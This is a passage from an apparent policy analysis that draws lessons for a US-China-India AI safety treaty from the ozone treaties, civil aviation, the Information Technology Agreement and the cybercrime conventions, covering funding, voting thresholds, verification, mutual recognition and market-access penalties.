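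In 1987 the United States pushed for deep cuts in CFCs, while the European Community, whose companies exported them, wanted smaller cuts. China and India did not join the Protocol on its original terms, which gave developing countries ten extra years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person annually. Both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and they argued that rich countries had done most of the damage and should help pay for substitutes.

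In June 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money probably mattered a great deal, since both had asked for it, but the trade bans were also starting around then.

The treaty links poorer countries' duties to this help. According to the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), their ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A country that cannot meet a limit because the help was inadequate can notify the secretariat, and the others may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. India could ask for a similar clause in an AI treaty, so that it could postpone its testing duties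 if the money for a testing body did not arrive.

Companies' interests changed too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed regulation until 1986, when it began to support international limits. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, and international limits would also bind its European competitors and create a market for the substitutes it was developing.

To change the limits on a listed chemical, the members first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they need a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. By 1992 the members had replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996.

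To change a threshold or test method, an AI treaty with many members could similarly require a majority of the countries that train frontier models and a majority of the rest. With only the four parties, the United States and China would each have a veto, because a majority of the first group would require both of them.

Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* reports that the Montreal Protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they later traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Air measurements could not expose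 a secret AI training run, because it releases no gas for neighbouring countries to detect.

AI also lacks the kind of substitutes that let people comply with the ozone treaty while giving up very little. A refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. With a frontier model, the ability that lets an attacker find flaws in a network also lets the network's owner repair them. Specialised models and better safeguards can replace some dangerous uses, but no single product offers all the benefits of a general-purpose model without its dangers. DuPont could profit from a ban because it had something else to sell, but a frontier developer facing a cap on training would have no equivalent replacement.

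### The Kigali Amendment

Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the members agreed in Kigali to cut them too. China and India have separate timetables.

| | US and EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years used for the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
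| Freeze at the baseline | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

UNEP, the UN's environment programme, lists India in a group of ten countries with later deadlines. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that very hot countries needed more time because some alternatives to HFCs worked less well there.

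The later baseline may help India as much as the later deadlines. In 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10% to 15% a year. If a country's use grows by 10% a year, moving the baseline four years later raises the HFC part of it by a factor of:

1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46

The country's limits for the following decades would then be up to 46% higher. Similarly, if an AI treaty based each country's training limit on its past use of compute, every government would have a reason to encourage more training before the limits were set.

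The American vote is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty. In September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American chemical companies had lobbied for it because they made the next generation of coolants. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat reports that all but one of the developed countries met their first targets. In developing countries, use began to fall before their limits applied. The amendment may have contributed to this early fall by encouraging companies to invest in alternatives, but the fall does not show that the limits themselves worked. India's freeze is more than a year away.

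The money is less secure. Experts estimated that the Multilateral Fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is between:

695 ÷ 1,692 ≈ 41% and 695 ÷ 1,230 ≈ 57%

of the estimate. A fund for AI testing and computing power could run short in the same way, so Indian negotiators might prefer a fixed amount of computing time to a promise that donors renew every three years.

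The Kigali Amendment's separate timetables support giving India longer to set up a testing body and publish safety plans. Delaying the tests themselves would be riskier. A few more years of Indian HFC use adds a small and fairly predictable amount of warming, whereas one untested model could cause serious harm in other countries within days. A grace period could therefore apply to India's regulator but not to any company there that trained a frontier model.

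### Civil aviation

Airlines could not fly abroad easily if every country had its own rules for aircraft and pilots. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. Its 36-member council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a new standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that cannot follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. Countries that meet the minimum standards can expect others to recognise their airworthiness certificates and pilot licences.

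Since 1999 ICAO has run mandatory audits of national regulators. The auditors check whether a country has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for fixing problems. ICAO publishes the results but cannot fine a country or ground its airlines.

The penalties come from countries that control valuable markets. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has itself assessed foreign regulators. If one fails, the airlines it oversees cannot add flights to the United States. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006, and sometimes bans every airline under a weak regulator.

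India experienced this system in January 2014, when the FAA downgraded the Indian regulator, partly because it had too few trained inspectors. Air India and Jet Airways could not add American routes, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Indian airlines' flights under their own names. India hired more inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015. ICAO had already criticised the regulator in 2012, so the FAA's decision was not the only pressure, but the restrictions gave India a clear commercial reason to act quickly.

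The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better aircraft, navigation and training explain much of this drop, and the effect of the audits is hard to separate from theirs.

Recognition also depends on trust, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA had let Boeing employees do part of the certification work, and other regulators relied heavily on the result. Two crashes killed 346 people. On 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, China grounded the aircraft. The EU and India followed on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. European officials then reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again, and Chinese airlines did not resume carrying passengers on it until 2023.

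Aviation is the best precedent for mutual recognition of AI tests and for certifying national AI regulators. The 737 MAX case also supports letting each party refuse a model that another has approved, and keeping developers from certifying their own work. But an aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it, while a user can download an open-weight model from anywhere. Engineers can also predict how a wing will behave under stress much better than evaluators can predict how a model will behave outside a test. A shared AI certificate would therefore offer less assurance than an aviation certificate, even if every regulator were honest.

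### The Information Technology Agreement

The Information Technology Agreement already abolishes tariffs on some of the technology behind AI, such as computers, chips and telecoms equipment. Twenty-nine governments, including the United States and the 15 countries then in the EU, adopted it in Singapore in December 1996. It was to take effect only once participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in the products it covers, a threshold they reached within months. India joined in 1997. China entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 with a promise to join the agreement, and did so in 2003.

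The participants charge no tariff on the listed products from any WTO member, including countries that keep their own tariffs. The 90% rule made this acceptable because the countries that stayed out accounted for too little of the trade to matter much.

Exports of the listed products rose from about $550 billion in 1996 to about $1.7 trillion in 2015, though cheaper chips and the spread of the internet would have caused much of this growth anyway. India's commerce ministry later blamed the agreement for almost wiping out the country's hardware industry and said the real winner was China, whose share of the world market rose from 2% to 14% between 2000 and 2011. The complaint is only partly fair, since Indian factories also suffered from poor roads and unreliable electricity, and India's software exporters benefited from cheaper computers.

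In 2015 more than 50 WTO members agreed to add 201 products to the Information Technology Agreement. India refused because it wanted to use tariffs to rebuild its electronics industry. China had held up the talks in 2013 by asking for many exceptions, and they resumed in earnest only after Obama and Xi settled their differences in Beijing in November 2014. The US-China understanding opened the way to a wider agreement, and supporters of bilateral AI talks hope this will happen again, but it did not bring India in.

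The product list did not keep up with new technology. The EU began to charge tariffs on some flat-panel displays, printers that could also scan and copy, and television boxes with internet access, arguing that the list did not cover them. A WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2010. India taxed smartphones and argued that its promises from the 1990s did not extend to new products. Panels ruled against India in 2023, but it appealed to a body that has not had enough judges to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. The rulings therefore have no legal force for now. Besides the regular updates discussed earlier, an AI treaty would need a way to settle disputes when one party blocks the court.

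The 90% rule could also help an AI treaty enter into force. Instead of counting ratifications, the treaty could require its parties to hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI. By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, the American and Chinese shares would together just reach that level:

75% + 15% = 90%

Neither country could then stay out while the other was bound. But a country outside an AI treaty could host the training that the members had restricted, whereas a country outside a tariff agreement does its members little harm. The rule would be good enough for shared tests and labels, but a limit on training would also need a way to deal with the remaining 10%.

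### Two cybercrime conventions

Governments have two cybercrime treaties because they could not agree on a single one. The Council of Europe opened the first, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. Its parties must outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud, and they help one another obtain electronic evidence. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). A country that did not help negotiate the convention can join only with the consent of every party, after a review of its laws and human rights safeguards.

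India has brought much of its law into line with the Budapest Convention without joining. According to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project, India stayed out because it had no part in the drafting and because it objects to a clause on access to data stored in other countries. The clause sometimes lets investigators obtain such data without asking the other government, if someone entitled to disclose it consents. *Why Haven’t India and Indonesia Signed Up For Anti-Spyware Dialogue?*, from the British think tank RUSI, notes that India has long been reluctant to sign agreements it had no say in negotiating. EU Cyber Direct reports that China also stayed out and backed Russia's campaign for a UN treaty.

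In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start work on a UN treaty, with the United States and European governments opposed (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025, *From Budapest to Hanoi*). China and India were in favour.

The negotiators disagreed mainly over what counts as a crime. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, Russia asked for a treaty against "extremism" and "subversion" but got one on hacking and fraud. Even so, neither convention defines "cybercrime". The UN text also provides for sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence punishable by at least four years in prison. Each country decides which offences carry such sentences, so critics fear that governments will use the provision against dissidents.

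Western governments won stronger human rights clauses in return. One clause rules out interpreting the UN convention as permitting the suppression of free expression. Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes to try to defeat such safeguards, but only about 20 countries sided with it each time. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus in December 2024.

China and the EU signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). India spent five years negotiating the text but signed only on 25 September 2026, after it and the other BRICS countries endorsed the convention at a summit in Delhi (Hindustan Times, *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit*, 2026). The United States has not signed, and the State Department told The Record at the time of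 the Hanoi ceremony that it was still reviewing the text.

By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three of the necessary 40 had ratified it (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Those three, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all opted out of the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice.

The Budapest Convention has influenced many countries that never joined it. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* says that 134 countries had criminal law largely in line with the convention by December 2025, at least 50 more than had joined it. That count comes from the Council of Europe, which promotes the convention, and it measures laws on paper, not how much cybercrime there is. A detailed AI treaty among like-minded countries might similarly become a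 model for others, including India.

Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a meeting is due in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, which includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. The EU wants evidence of a gap before it accepts any new offence, and wants new offences to be narrow.

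This dispute shows the risk of agreeing on a general AI convention now and leaving the details for later, because a protocol can reopen arguments over political speech that the main treaty seemed to have settled. It also strengthens the earlier argument for a closed list of dangers. The comparison with cybercrime is limited, however, because all four governments want to punish hackers, and they cooperate after a crime has been committed. A testing clause would restrict companies that those governments want to succeed, and it would do so before anyone was harmed.

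### Whether treaties change behaviour

These cases vary so much that a few successes prove little about treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022) is the largest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. The research team's leader wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not.

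The team also compared the treaty features that negotiators can choose. Only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend enforcement mechanisms to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

The evidence covers fewer treaties than some accounts suggest. *Lessons for COP30* describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist. If each of the 224 studies had examined one different treaty, together they would have covered:

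224 ÷ 250,000 ≈ 0.09%

The bias described in the previous section also applies to enforcement clauses, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Trade is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can soon see the effects of a tariff cut in customs records. A treaty to prevent a rare disaster may work for decades without producing a measurable result.

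The researchers concluded that effective treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, not through slower legal processes. This gives some support to political commitments and regular talks like the SI Dialogue, but penalties are still needed when a government or company has a strong reason to cheat.

In an AI treaty, the most practical penalty would be the loss of market access, as in aviation and the ozone treaty. Suppose the agreed tests would cost a developer $50 million, and exclusion from the other parties' markets would cost it $2 billion in profit. It would save money by testing whenever the chance of exclusion for skipping the tests was above:

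$50 million ÷ $2,000 million = 2.5%

A small chance of exclusion would therefore be enough if governments were willing to exclude a popular model. Europe's reaction to the June cut-off suggests that many governments would hesitate. They could make the threat more believable by applying it only to new models, so that customers would not lose one they already relied on.
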